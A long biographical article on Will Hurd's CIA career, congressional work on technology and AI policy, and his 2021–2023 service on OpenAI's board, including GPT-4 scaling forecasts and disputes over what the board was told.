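# Will Hurd: CIA officer, Texas congressman and OpenAI board member

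## Computer science, the CIA and the road to Congress, 1995–2014

Will Hurd (born 1977) is an American former intelligence officer and Republican politician. He spent nine years in the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), represented Texas's 23rd congressional district from 2015 to 2021, and sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from May 2021 to June 2023. When OpenAI (2021) announced his appointment, it said its goal required expertise in both public policy and technology. That combination is the main reason his views on AI draw notice, since few former members of Congress have helped govern a company that builds it. In his January 2024 Politico Magazine article, *I Was on the Board of OpenAI*, he wrote that a briefing on the model that became GPT-4 had left him "freaked out". The Hill reported his call for guardrails on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI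 that can learn and do most intellectual work across fields at a human level or better. Hurd also uses the term "alignment", which means making an AI system act as people intend.

### San Antonio and Texas A&M

In *National Cybersecurity, AI, and Congress*, an interview with the Harvard Political Review, Hurd recalled a high-school internship at the Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in San Antonio. He interned with a woman who worked in robotics, and decided to major in computer science because she had. This is his own account, but it is consistent with Texas Monthly's *Will Hurd Has Defied Both Liberals and Donald Trump* (April 2019), the fullest published account of his early life, which describes a schoolboy keen on maths, computers and robotics.

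Hurd graduated from John Marshall High School in 1995 and planned to attend Stanford, which had accepted him. A school counsellor kept urging him to look at Texas A&M University first. He visited largely to end the pressure, and changed his mind. He enrolled at Texas A&M as a Terry Scholar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Meet Will Hurd, Republican Presidential Candidate* (2023) describes the scholarship as a four-year award for students with financial need, good grades and signs of leadership.

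By his own account, Hurd saw a sign in his first year offering two journalism classes in Mexico City for $425, when he had $450 in the bank. The trip got him interested in other countries, and he added international studies to computer science. Texas Monthly calls this a double major, but his official House biography, *HURD, William Ballard*, lists international studies as a minor, as does a profile from his student days that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes. A minor is probably right. The extra courses kept him at A&M for a fifth year, which he used to run for student body president.

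Hurd was not an obvious winner because the Corps of Cadets, A&M's military training programme, often voted as a bloc for one of its own, and he was not a member. But some of his friends in the Corps campaigned for him in its dormitories. He could also point to his experience leading the student union, which had a budget of $5.6 million. He won and became the university's third Black student body president.

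A few months into Hurd's term, an accident made him a public figure. Every autumn A&M students built a huge tower of logs, known as Bonfire, and burned it around the time of the football game against the University of Texas. At 2:42 a.m. on 18 November 1999 the unfinished tower collapsed onto the students working on it. Twelve people died and 27 were injured. (The House biography wrongly dates the collapse to August 1999.) A friend woke Hurd with a phone call, and he went to the site and helped organise the rescue. Afterwards he spoke at memorial services, comforted families and represented the student body on television. Robert Gates, a former CIA director who had just become interim dean of A&M's school of government, watched him and was impressed.

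By then Hurd already had the CIA in mind. He told the Harvard Political Review that he got the idea from a former CIA man with amazing stories who gave a guest lecture to an international studies class. According to Texas Monthly, however, Hurd took a whole seminar in the spring of 1998, "Cold War Rhetoric and Intelligence", under James Olson, a longtime CIA officer who had worked against the KGB in Moscow. The Texas Tribune's *Hurd Defies the Odds. Can He Last?* (2015) also says he took a class with an ex-CIA man. The seminar account is better because it gives the teacher's name, the course title and the term; Hurd may have shortened the story for an interview. He had been thinking about a job at IBM, but Olson encouraged him to apply to the agency, and Gates helped him along, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Hurd told people that he was joining the State Department.

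### What a CIA operations officer does

Hurd's job title was operations officer. The CIA's *Operations Officer* (2009), a careers notice from five months before he left the agency, describes people who collect human intelligence, which is information from people rather than from satellites or intercepted messages. The notice divides the work into spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and handling sources.

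These are successive stages. An officer first spots someone with access to information that the US government wants, such as a clerk in a foreign defence ministry. The officer then assesses what the clerk knows and whether money, a grievance or a conviction would move them to share it. Development is the slow stage, in which the officer builds a relationship, usually under an innocent pretext. At recruitment, the officer asks the clerk to spy. From then on the officer handles the source by arranging secret meetings, asking questions, passing on the answers and trying to keep the person from getting caught. Intelligence officers call the foreigner who agrees to spy the "agent", though newspapers often use that word for Hurd himself.

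The CIA now calls the post case officer. It hires at entry level and trains recruits through classes, practical exercises and a series of interim assignments. Officers then spend most of their careers in overseas postings of several years each. Hurd joined at 22, straight from university, which was usual for a beginner. Gates told Texas Monthly that the work takes the skills of a very good salesman, because the officer is "selling betrayal of your government". Hurd said in the Texas Tribune that his job was "to recruit spies and steal secrets".

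### Nine years in the agency

According to the House biography, Hurd served in the CIA from 2000 to 2009, working undercover in India, Pakistan and Afghanistan and holding positions in Washington and New York. He trained in 2000 and 2001. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 he moved into counterterrorism, joined the agency's Near East Division, grew a beard and learned what he calls "survival Urdu". In his cover job abroad, he stamped visas at a consulate and escorted visiting dignitaries. In Afghanistan, his last posting, he supervised eight to ten officers while still running his own sources.

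Most of this period remains classified. The Texas Tribune noted that this left Democratic opponents with little to use against him in advertisements. The secrecy also means that the evidence for what he did varies considerably in quality.

The best witness is Philip Reilly, who supervised the CIA's day-to-day operations in Afghanistan and saw Hurd's work firsthand. He told Texas Monthly that Hurd ran "very sensitive operations" and reported information accurately even when it contradicted what the military believed. Gates said that colleagues saw Hurd as a possible future head of the Clandestine Service, the CIA's spying arm. But Gates had left the agency years before Hurd joined and was repeating what he had heard. He also endorsed Hurd in 2014, the first time he had backed anyone in a House race. Still, two senior officials confirm on the record that Hurd was a well-regarded case officer,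 and most former spies don't have that kind of confirmation.

Other details come only from Hurd. He says that on 12 September 2001 he was the fourth employee of the new unit that "prosecuted the war in Afghanistan". He also describes driving to a secret meeting in a South Asian country he does not name. In his account, an alley that should have been empty held a couple of thousand people, his Toyota ran over a woman's foot, and the crowd began to shake the car. He got out, found a man who spoke English, paid for a rickshaw to take the woman to hospital, and drove off to applause. The Texas Tribune printed the story as he told it, and outsiders cannot tell whether he embellished it.

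His biographies are not much more specific. The Council on Foreign Relations' *William Hurd*, a profile of him as a member of its own board, credits him with helping to disrupt the smuggling of nuclear materials into the United States but gives no date, place or case. His official congressional biography, available as Government Executive's *Congressman Will Hurd (R-Texas)*, places his undercover service in "the Middle East and South Asia". The three foreign countries on record are India, Pakistan and Afghanistan, so "the Middle East" may reflect the name of his division more than where he lived.

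### The briefings that turned him to politics

Hurd says he left the CIA because of his experience briefing members of Congress, which was part of his job. In the version he told Texas Monthly, he briefed lawmakers from the House Intelligence Committee on the state of the war after a bomb went off near the US embassy in Kabul in 2008. One lawmaker could not tell Sunni from Shia Muslims, the two main branches of Islam, at a time when conflict between them had brought Iraq close to civil war. Hurd was shocked that such people were making the decisions and thought he could do better.

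This account also relies on Hurd's word, and the number of ignorant lawmakers varies between versions. In the Texas Tribune's 2015 profile, he said that many of the members he briefed could not tell Sunni from Shia. In the magazine's 2019 version, it was one unnamed member. The Council on Foreign Relations again said "many" in 2023. His claim that he gave briefings and found them frustrating is easy to accept, and the House biography repeats it. The Sunni and Shia detail, like the alley story, is a good anecdote from a man who was by then running for office or holding it.

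Over dinner in Washington, Stoney Burke, an old A&M friend who had worked for a Democratic congressman, asked Hurd whether he had considered running for Congress. Burke then put him in touch with a Republican staffer, who suggested the 23rd district of Texas. Hurd had to ask what that was. Gates remembers meeting Hurd in Kabul in early 2009 and hearing that he planned to leave the CIA and run. Gates told him bluntly that he could not see why anyone would want to. Hurd left the CIA on 19 August 2009, his thirty-second birthday. He says that the next day he emailed "ten thousand of my closest friends" to announce that he was a candidate and had been a spy.

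### Crumpton Group and FusionX

Between the CIA and Congress, Hurd worked for two private firms. The Council on Foreign Relations lists him as a partner at Crumpton Group from 2009 to 2013 and a senior adviser at FusionX from 2009 to 2014, so the jobs overlapped with both of his campaigns.

Crumpton Group is a Washington consultancy whose founder, Henry Crumpton, had a long career in the CIA's Clandestine Service. National Review (2016) reported that Hurd advised on cybersecurity there, while his congressional biography describes the firm as helping businesses expand into foreign markets. Both may be true, since a company entering an unfamiliar country has reason to check both its partners and the security of its email.

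FusionX was a cybersecurity firm, and the same biography lists manufacturers, banks, retailers and owners of critical infrastructure (such as power grids and pipelines) among the businesses whose problems Hurd dealt with. Such a firm typically begins by working out what a client has that an intruder would want. With the client's permission, its staff then try to break in using the methods of criminals or foreign governments, and report how far they got. The client receives a list of weaknesses in order of urgency, advice on fixing them, and often help planning for a real attack that succeeds. A former case officer can contribute to this work even if he writes no code, because many intrusions start by deceiving an employee.

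The extent of Hurd's role is less clear. The Texas Tribune wrote that he left the CIA "to help start a cybersecurity company", while the other accounts describe him as an adviser or a consultant. They mention the types of clients but don't identify any clients or projects.

### The 23rd district

Hurd chose an enormous, mostly rural district that was hard for either party to hold. In 2010 it ran from parts of San Antonio to a corner of El Paso and included all of Big Bend National Park. The Texas Tribune (2010) estimated that it covered roughly 600 miles of the Mexican border and judged that it had leaned Democratic since it was redrawn in 2006. By 2014, after further changes to its boundaries, it covered all or part of 29 counties and about 800 miles of the border, more than a third of the total length. Hurd liked to say that it took ten and a half hours to drive across. About 70 percent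 of its residents were Latino.

Hurd was a Black Republican from the San Antonio suburbs, and before 2009 he had never visited any part of the district west of greater San Antonio. He did not try to hide this from voters.

Five Republicans entered the primary of March 2010. Hurd came first with 9,664 votes (33.7 percent), just ahead of Francisco "Quico" Canseco, a San Antonio lawyer and businessman, with 9,222, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Race Summary Report* (2012). Texas requires a majority, so the two went to a runoff on 13 April. Party leaders argued that a Hispanic candidate stood a better chance in November. Hurd pointed to his first-place finish and stayed in, but lost by 53 percent to 47. *2010 Republican Party Primary Runoff Election* records 13,698 voters, half the turnout in March, so he lost by only 700 or 800 votes. Canseco then unseated the Democratic incumbent,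 Ciro Rodriguez, but lost the seat in 2012 to another Democrat, Pete Gallego.

Hurd ran again in 2014. He led Canseco by 10,378 votes to 10,219 in the first round and this time won the runoff, by 59.5 percent to 40.5, as The Texas Tribune's *U.S. House of Representatives District 23* shows. The House biography links his nomination to an endorsement from the San Antonio Express-News, but that cannot fully explain it, because the newspaper had also endorsed him in 2010, when he lost. More money and a known name probably mattered more, and Canseco had by then lost the seat once.

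Immigration dominated the general election. Large numbers of unaccompanied children from Central America and Mexico had reached the Texas border that summer, and Hurd drew on his CIA experience to argue that the government should treat drug traffickers and people smugglers as an intelligence problem as well as a police one. He and Gallego agreed that legal immigration needed to work better, but they differed on amnesty for people already in the country illegally, which Hurd opposed. Americans for Prosperity, the political group of the billionaire brothers Charles and David Koch, bought advertisements supporting him.

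On 4 November 2014 Hurd won with 57,459 votes (49.8 percent) to Gallego's 55,037 (47.7 percent), a margin of 2,422. A Libertarian, Ruben Corvalan, took 2,933 votes, more than Hurd's margin. These figures come from Ballotpedia's *Texas' 23rd Congressional District elections, 2014*. An unofficial state count, the Texas Secretary of State's *Race Summary Report* (2015), has a few hundred more votes for each of the two leading candidates and the same percentages. It also shows that Hurd won because of the early vote, in which he led by 3,247, while Gallego led by nearly 800 among everyone else.

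Strategists in both parties told the Texas Tribune that a Republican wave had also helped Hurd, as had late news about the border and crises abroad, which suited a former CIA officer. The Democratic candidate for governor, at the top of the ballot, lost by 20 points. The district had changed hands for the third election in a row (The Texas Tribune, 2014), and Hurd became the first Black Republican elected to Congress from Texas. Within a few weeks the Democrats' House campaign committee announced that it would try to unseat him in 2016, but he held the seat that year and again in 2018.

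## Technology oversight and AI policy in Congress, 2015–2021

Hurd took his seat in January 2015, and Republicans made him chairman of the House Oversight Committee's Information Technology Subcommittee. Newcomers rarely chair House panels, which tend to go to longer-serving members. The U.S. House of Representatives biography links the choice to his intelligence career. His computer science degree was another rare qualification, though he was modest about it, telling a hearing in 2018 that if AI had run on Fortran 77, an old programming language, "I'd be your guy."

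Chairing the subcommittee gave Hurd a platform but little direct power. The subcommittee could call witnesses, question them under oath and publish what it learned. It also graded federal agencies on how well they followed a 2014 law on buying and managing technology. In February 2018, Hurd warned agencies' technology chiefs that he would start asking what they were doing with AI. But the subcommittee could not pass laws, set agencies' budgets or order them to replace their computers. Other committees also controlled subjects that mattered for AI. When Darrell Issa, a California Republican, wanted to discuss limits on companies' legal liability, he noted that the subject belonged to the Judiciary Committee. Hurd remained chair until January 2019, when Democrats took control of the House and he moved to the Appropriations Committee, which handles government spending.

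### Three terms in a swing district

Hurd never had a safe seat. In 2016 he beat Pete Gallego again, by about 3,000 votes, in what was then the most expensive House race in Texas history. In 2018 he beat Gina Ortiz Jones, a former Air Force intelligence officer, by 926 votes out of 210,069. He broke with Donald Trump several times. He opposed the border wall, wanting sensors and fibre-optic cable instead, and voted against the Republican health care bill of 2017. In 2019 he was one of 13 House Republicans who voted to reject the emergency declaration Trump used to fund the wall. But in December 2019 he voted against both articles of impeachment, arguing that the House had not heard proof of bribery or extortion beyond a reasonable doubt. He had announced on 1 August that he would not run in 2020.

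The House biography credits Hurd with four laws in his first term, more than any other new member. Three dealt with his district or its border officers. The fourth, in 2015, required the Department of Homeland Security to streamline its computer systems.

### The OPM breach and the government's old computers

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed that hackers had stolen data on millions of people, including people who had applied for security clearances. A foreign intelligence service could use this data to find people with access to secrets and work out how to pressure them, which is roughly the work Hurd had done at the CIA.

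According to his House biography, on 15 July Hurd ran a hearing on the breach of federal personnel records. The biography's footnote titles it *Cybersecurity: The Department of the Interior* and lists it as a joint hearing of two subcommittees. Both descriptions can be right, because an Interior Department data centre had stored some of the stolen records. In his opening statement, Hurd said federal agencies had "a long way to go" on cybersecurity.

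Hurd's main legislative response to outdated federal computer systems was the Modernizing Government Technology Act. Old systems are hard to defend, partly because manufacturers stop issuing security fixes for them, and hard to replace, because running them uses up most of agencies' annual technology budgets. After Hurd had pushed the bill for about two years, Congress included it in the defence authorisation act for 2018, which also banned Russian cybersecurity products from government systems. Nextgov's *GOP presidential hopeful Hurd campaigns on AI policy* calls him a co-sponsor, but the House bill was his own.

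The act created the Technology Modernization Fund, which started with $100 million. An agency with an outdated system submits a proposal to a board of government technology officials. If the board approves it, the agency receives money in instalments as the project meets agreed milestones. Under the original design, the agency repaid the fund within about five years, using what it saved by switching off the old system, and the repayments financed other projects.

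Agencies have difficulty repaying the fund for security projects, because a security upgrade mostly prevents losses and doesn't free up money the way moving email to a cheaper service does. The first awards, in 2018, paid for a website for farmers at the Department of Agriculture, cloud email at the Department of Energy, and a move off an old mainframe at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. In 2021 Congress added $1 billion and the Biden administration relaxed the repayment terms. One of that year's awards went to OPM for network security. Still, the federal government was spending about $90 billion a year on technology when the fund began, so Hurd's $100 million was closer to a pilot scheme than to the overhaul he wanted.

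### Encryption

Hurd also supported strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Law enforcement agencies have asked for "backdoors", built-in ways to read encrypted messages, to keep investigations from stalling. In an interview after he left Congress, Hurd told the Harvard Political Review that the government should strengthen rather than weaken encryption, because people's digital lives deserve as much protection as their physical ones.

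The usual technical argument against a backdoor is that it is a deliberate weakness, and engineers have no reliable way to reserve it for the police. A criminal or a foreign spy who finds it can use it too. Without backdoors, investigators will sometimes fail to get evidence that exists nowhere else. Hurd acknowledged why they want access but still favored privacy. In the same interview, he named quantum computing as the most pressing technological threat to the United States, because most critical infrastructure has not yet adopted encryption that could withstand it.

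### The 2018 hearings on AI

In 2018, the House Subcommittee on Information Technology held three hearings on AI. Hurd ran them with Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat and the subcommittee's senior minority member. The first, Part I of *Game Changers* (2018), took place on 14 February. The witnesses were Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel, Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Ian Buck of NVIDIA.

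The panel broadly agreed that Washington should provide more research money, more public data and better computing education, and Intel and Etzioni especially wanted light regulation. Etzioni thought Congress should regulate applications, such as self-driving cars or a talking Barbie that collects information from children, rather than the field itself. When Kelly asked how much the government should spend each year, nobody had a figure, though Etzioni suggested "much more than China".

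Isbell and Etzioni disagreed about transparency. Isbell said that a system should be able to explain its decisions, so that someone it rates as a high risk can learn why. Etzioni replied by asking whether a parent would want their child diagnosed by a system that is easy to understand and 80 percent accurate or by an opaque one that is 99 percent accurate. That is a good question about medicine, but it does not carry over easily to the courts. Doctors can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right. If a judge keeps someone in jail because of a risk score, nobody learns what that person would have done if released, so the accuracy figure is in doubt and the explanation matters more.

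Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had worked at MIT's AI laboratory, asked when a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that a person could not tell it from a human. Khosrowshahi said more than 20 years. Buck said decades, and compared the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni expected machines to fool people much sooner, but put true human-level intelligence at least 20 to 25 years away. He told members that AI was a tool and "not something that's going to take over". He thought the next big milestone was a system that could handle many tasks without engineers retraining it for each one, and called that very far off, though large language models could do it a few years later.

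The House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018) describes the hearing of 7 March as an examination of how agencies could use AI to improve services. Keith Nakasone of the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, told the subcommittee about a trial of software that checks vendors' offers against federal databases. Contract officers had made these checks by reading dozens of pages across several systems.

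OpenAI appeared at the last hearing, on 18 April, three years before Hurd joined its board. Part III of the House Subcommittee on Information Technology's *Game Changers* (2018) records testimony from Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, alongside Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association, Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI, and Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity researcher at Harvard. Clark wanted the government to measure AI's progress, partly through competitions, to get early warning of dangerous capabilities. Issa asked him whether the United States should control AI exports as it does satellite exports. Clark preferred international norms and doubted that export controls could work, because AI was software that ran on ordinary computers and used mathematics that people learn in high school.

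Buchanan answered Kelly's question about privacy by describing differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to personal data. In his example, every member of Congress is asked whether they have committed a crime, and each flips a coin before answering. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails flip again and let the second coin determine their answer. If the true share of offenders is *p*, the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. So if 30 percent say yes, the true figure is about 10 percent, but no individual yes proves that the person committed a crime. Kelly and Hurd both volunteered that they had committed no crimes.

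Buchanan also spoke most directly about the danger of losing control of AI. He said the topic made people think of the Terminator films, but the real problem was subtler, "though the risk is still quite severe". Researchers had barely begun to study it. Issa played a recording of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, being shut down, and argued that people must be able to query an algorithm and diagnose its faults. Hurd asked Lyons about the next technical milestone. When she named systems that can do more general tasks, he asked whether that was nine months, a decade or 20 years away. She thought it was probably decades away. He asked what stood in the way, and she said she was not the right person to answer. Many of his questions were about nearer-term problems, such as how to detect bias and whether an algorithm's decisions should be open to audit.

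### The white paper

That September, Hurd and Kelly (2018) summarized the hearings in *Rise of the Machines*. They described AI as an immature technology that could disrupt every part of society, and warned that American leadership in it was "no longer guaranteed". Their main recommendation was to steadily increase federal research spending, though they named no amount.

The paper covers four risks, beginning with job losses. Hurd and Kelly quoted an Oxford estimate that automation threatened about 47 percent of US employment and an OECD estimate that about 14 percent of jobs in its member countries were at high risk. They recommended more education and retraining, which would be sensible under either figure, and did not try to reconcile the two. On privacy, they cited the theft of data on 145.5 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax and asked federal agencies to check whether existing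 privacy rules covered AI.

On bias, they cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software some judges used to predict reoffending had wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Hurd and Kelly wanted any government body that uses AI for consequential decisions about people to ensure that its algorithms are "accountable and inspectable", which put them closer to Isbell than to Etzioni. On the last risk, malicious use, they drew on a report that OpenAI had helped write about more effective cyberattacks, and described fake videos and an experiment in which a few stickers made self-driving cars misread stop signs. They asked the government to prepare for such harms but said little about how.

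They were cautious about regulation and thought the government should first check whether existing rules already covered a risk, adding new ones only where those fell short. They wanted a widely agreed standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products before any new regulation, and saw the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as having a key role in writing it. The paper contains nothing like the AI permit that Hurd proposed in 2023. They also asked the Senate to pass the OPEN Government Data Act, which makes non-sensitive federal data public, and it became law as part of a larger act.

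Hurd and Kelly defined "general AI" as AI that can move between tasks by reasoning, noted that witnesses considered it underdeveloped, and took their examples only from narrow AI, which does specific tasks. Their four risks do not include loss of human control. This was a reasonable reading of what most of their witnesses had told them, but Congress was considering AGI in 2018. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's staff memo *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made research towards AGI an explicit subject of a hearing that June. Hurd and Kelly knew of the hearing, since their paper lists it.

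### The 2020 resolution

Hurd's last AI project in Congress, a resolution on national AI strategy, grew out of meetings that a Washington think tank organised with business, academics, civil society and government, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *1 Pager on National AI Strategy Resolution* (2020). In September 2020 he was still "twisting arms" for co-sponsors. An article on Rep. Robin Kelly's website, *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (2020), reported that he hoped the resolution would give the next couple of congresses a framework for debating the details.

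ProPublica's *H.RES.1250* shows that Hurd introduced the final version of the resolution on 4 December and that the House agreed to it without objection four days later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing the Sense of the House of Representatives* records that Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, obtained unanimous consent to take it from six committees and consider it immediately. Donnellan's *A National Artificial Intelligence Strategy is Key to U.S. Leadership* lists four Democratic and four Republican co-sponsors, including Kelly, Don Beyer, Elise Stefanik and Frank Lucas. The bipartisan support was real, although the resolution was also easy to support because it imposed no obligations.

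The House's *H. Res. 1250* (2020) sets out five principles for a national AI strategy: global leadership, a prepared workforce, national security, effective research, and ethics (including bias, fairness and privacy). Among other things, it recommends more money for computer science teaching, federal hiring that does not exclude skilled people without degrees, and studying a national computing and data resource for researchers. It describes export controls on semiconductors and the equipment to make them as important tools against China and Russia. At least on hardware, then, Hurd and his partners were closer to Issa than to Clark.

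The resolution does not mention AGI or loss of control. The closest passage covers talks with China and Russia about "shared concerns about artificial intelligence safety" and crisis communications to prevent accidental use or escalation. The resolution also advises security agencies to give AI only non-critical tasks until the systems are reliable enough for more. These provisions concern AI malfunctions in a military setting and are more specific than anything on the subject in the 2018 paper.

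### Two claims about his record

Hurd later described this work in grander terms. In *Will Robots Take My Job?* (2023), he wrote that he had held the first congressional hearing on AI in 2015 and had written the national AI strategy "which Congress passed and President Trump signed into law in 2020". He repeated the 2015 date to the Harvard Political Review.

Hurd's own white paper with Kelly contradicts the 2015 date for the first congressional hearing on AI. It counted six such hearings up to September 2018, the earliest in the Senate in 2016. In *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a speech on the House floor, Kelly (2020) dated the hearing she held with Hurd to early 2018, though she too called it the first in Congress. Axios' *First AI plan in Republican primary* made the same mistake, then corrected it to say that Hurd chaired the first AI hearing in the House, in 2018. The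 2015 date may come from the year he became chairman.

The claim about the strategy is less accurate. H. Res. 1250 is a simple resolution, which states the opinion of the House alone. It does not go to the Senate or the president, and it does not become law. MeriTalk's *National AI Strategy Bill Clears the House* called it non-binding at the time. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists a related version, H. Con. Res. 116, which was meant for both chambers, but presidents do not sign concurrent resolutions either. The resolution also offers principles to guide a strategy rather than quite being one, and its findings cite a 2016 federal AI research plan and an executive order on AI by Trump.

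A different AI measure, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, did become law at about this time. It created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and told NIST to develop voluntary guidance on AI risks. It overlaps with Hurd's resolution, for instance on shared computing for researchers, and he may have confused the two. But Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Science Committee, had introduced it in March 2020. Congress attached it to the annual defence bill, which the House approved on 8 December, the same day it approved the resolution. Trump did not sign the defence bill either. He vetoed it, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021, two days before Hurd left office.

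## On OpenAI's board, 2021–2023

Hurd joined OpenAI's board on 3 May 2021, four months after he left Congress. Few people outside the field knew the company, and he told the Harvard Political Review that people thought its goal was ridiculous. In the same interview he mistakenly said he joined in November 2022, a year and a half after OpenAI announced his appointment. He may have been thinking of ChatGPT's release that month.

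### What the nonprofit board controlled

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a commercial arm that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) called this arm a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in. Everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

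The nonprofit's board controlled the commercial arm. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter came before their own financial interests. OpenAI said it would merge with another organisation that shared its values, at its investors' expense, to avoid a race that would compromise safety. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the commercial arm, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, also lists a commitment to a majority of independent directors among the old structure's safeguards.

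Much of the public evidence about how this worked in practice comes from a 2026 trial. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge accepted the jury's verdict and dismissed his claims. David Schizer, a former Columbia Law School dean and one of Musk's paid experts, said that a nonprofit's directors oversee the staff without managing them, according to Piedmont Exedra. He said the directors also choose the chief executive, judge the chief executive's work and may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission.

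Directors also voted on large deals. Local News Matters (2026) reported that Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023 and an associate of Musk, voted for that year's contract with Microsoft, which brought in $10 billion. She also recalled a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its chairman, had a financial interest. Both disclosed their interest and did not vote. The report does not mention Hurd. A single director could do little except ask questions, and he depended on the executives he was overseeing for answers.

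### Why OpenAI wanted Hurd

In OpenAI's announcement, Altman praised Hurd's understanding of both AI and public policy, and Brockman said that "AI public policy expert" was not a common title. The company also cited Hurd's national AI strategy, calling it legislation, though it was a non-binding House resolution. Hurd said he had been "blown away" by OpenAI's scientific advances.

Hurd told the Harvard Political Review that he and Altman were already friends. Start-up founders often put friends on their boards, but the friendship is relevant to Hurd's later criticism of the directors who dismissed Altman.

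Hurd's main job while on the board was managing director at Allen & Company, a New York investment bank that advises media and technology companies. The job could have created conflicts of interest, but nobody seems to have accused him of one. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, a blog post based on tax filings and archived web pages, Loeber sharply criticizes other directors' conflicts but lists none for Hurd.

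Hurd's arrival brought the board to nine. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. The outsiders were Hurd, Zilis, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Holden Karnofsky, founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined in September. Karnofsky left that autumn because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor.

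### The GPT-4 briefing

Hurd's best-known memory of his time on the board is a briefing on GPT-4. The Hill's *Hurd says he was 'freaked out' by briefing while on OpenAI board* quotes him as saying only one other experience in more than two decades of national security work had affected him that way. He gives no date. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so the briefing probably took place around the second half of 2022.

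He also does not describe what the model did, so his story is better evidence of his reaction than of GPT-4's abilities. His reaction is easy to understand, because witnesses at his hearings four years earlier had called general-purpose systems a distant prospect, and this model could write code, answer exam questions and hold a conversation. He took GPT-4 to be the first step towards AGI, which he has compared to nuclear fission, a source of both energy and bombs.

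In *I Was on the Board of OpenAI*, Hurd writes that a "supermajority" of the board's conversations during his time there were about safety and alignment. Outsiders cannot check that proportion without the minutes. But safety was on the agenda, since OpenAI and Microsoft had created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release, and Toner testified that she followed its work while she was a director.

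### "Mathematical certainty"

Hurd also writes that at every meeting engineers could demonstrate "with mathematical certainty" the potential future advances of AI. He does not say what they showed, but he probably means scaling curves, which OpenAI's researchers had used since 2020 to predict how a larger model would perform. These predictions were impressive but much narrower than his phrase suggests.

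A language model learns by guessing the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its *loss* measures how badly it guesses. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, relates loss to the amount of computation in training:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the computation, c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, and a and b are constants, where b is negative. The engineers train a series of small models, fit the curve to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a model they have not built yet. If b were −0.05, ten times the computation would cut the part of the loss above c by about 11 percent. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used about 10,000 times less computation.

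The engineers could also forecast some test scores. They predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems of a given difficulty on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group, but the other forecasts were good. The method did not help with a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or its outcome. Larger models had been getting worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have given the wrong answer.

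Even a perfect forecast of loss would not have shown the directors whether GPT-4 would follow instructions, or whether criminals could get it to help them. Toner describes the science very differently from Hurd. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, quote her saying that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which leaves no clear-cut way to test for safety. On that point, her view is closer than his to the technical record. The curves gave Hurd good reason to expect much stronger models, but they were of little use on safety and alignment, which by his account took up most of the board's time.

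### ChatGPT and what the directors knew

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when Hurd had been a director for 18 months. Toner said on a podcast in 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this in her testimony for the Musk trial and added that she was used to the board not being well informed.

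Zilis backed her up, testifying that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about a launch on that scale without any communication to directors, according to Robertson and colleagues. That would include Hurd, though she may have been speaking loosely.

Toner and Zilis's account of the launch is probably right, though all three former directors may be biased. Toner voted to dismiss Altman, Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, and Hurd is Altman's friend. But Toner told her story two years before the trial, and Zilis agrees with her about the launch even though she considered Altman a friend and sent him a kind message after his dismissal.

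Toner's account is consistent with Hurd's, since he describes what directors discussed at meetings and she describes a decision that executives made without telling the board. OpenAI's managers may also have thought ChatGPT was too minor to report, because it ran on an older, weaker model than the one that had alarmed Hurd.

Toner's other statements are harder to reconcile with his picture of a board that had safety under control. She testified that Altman did not give directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, and that she learned Microsoft had released a version of a model without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's 2025 book on Altman, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that three enhancements to GPT-4 had passed safety review, when only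 one had. Long discussions of safety are worth much less if the directors have wrong information. Hurd's article mentions neither this problem nor the launch of ChatGPT.

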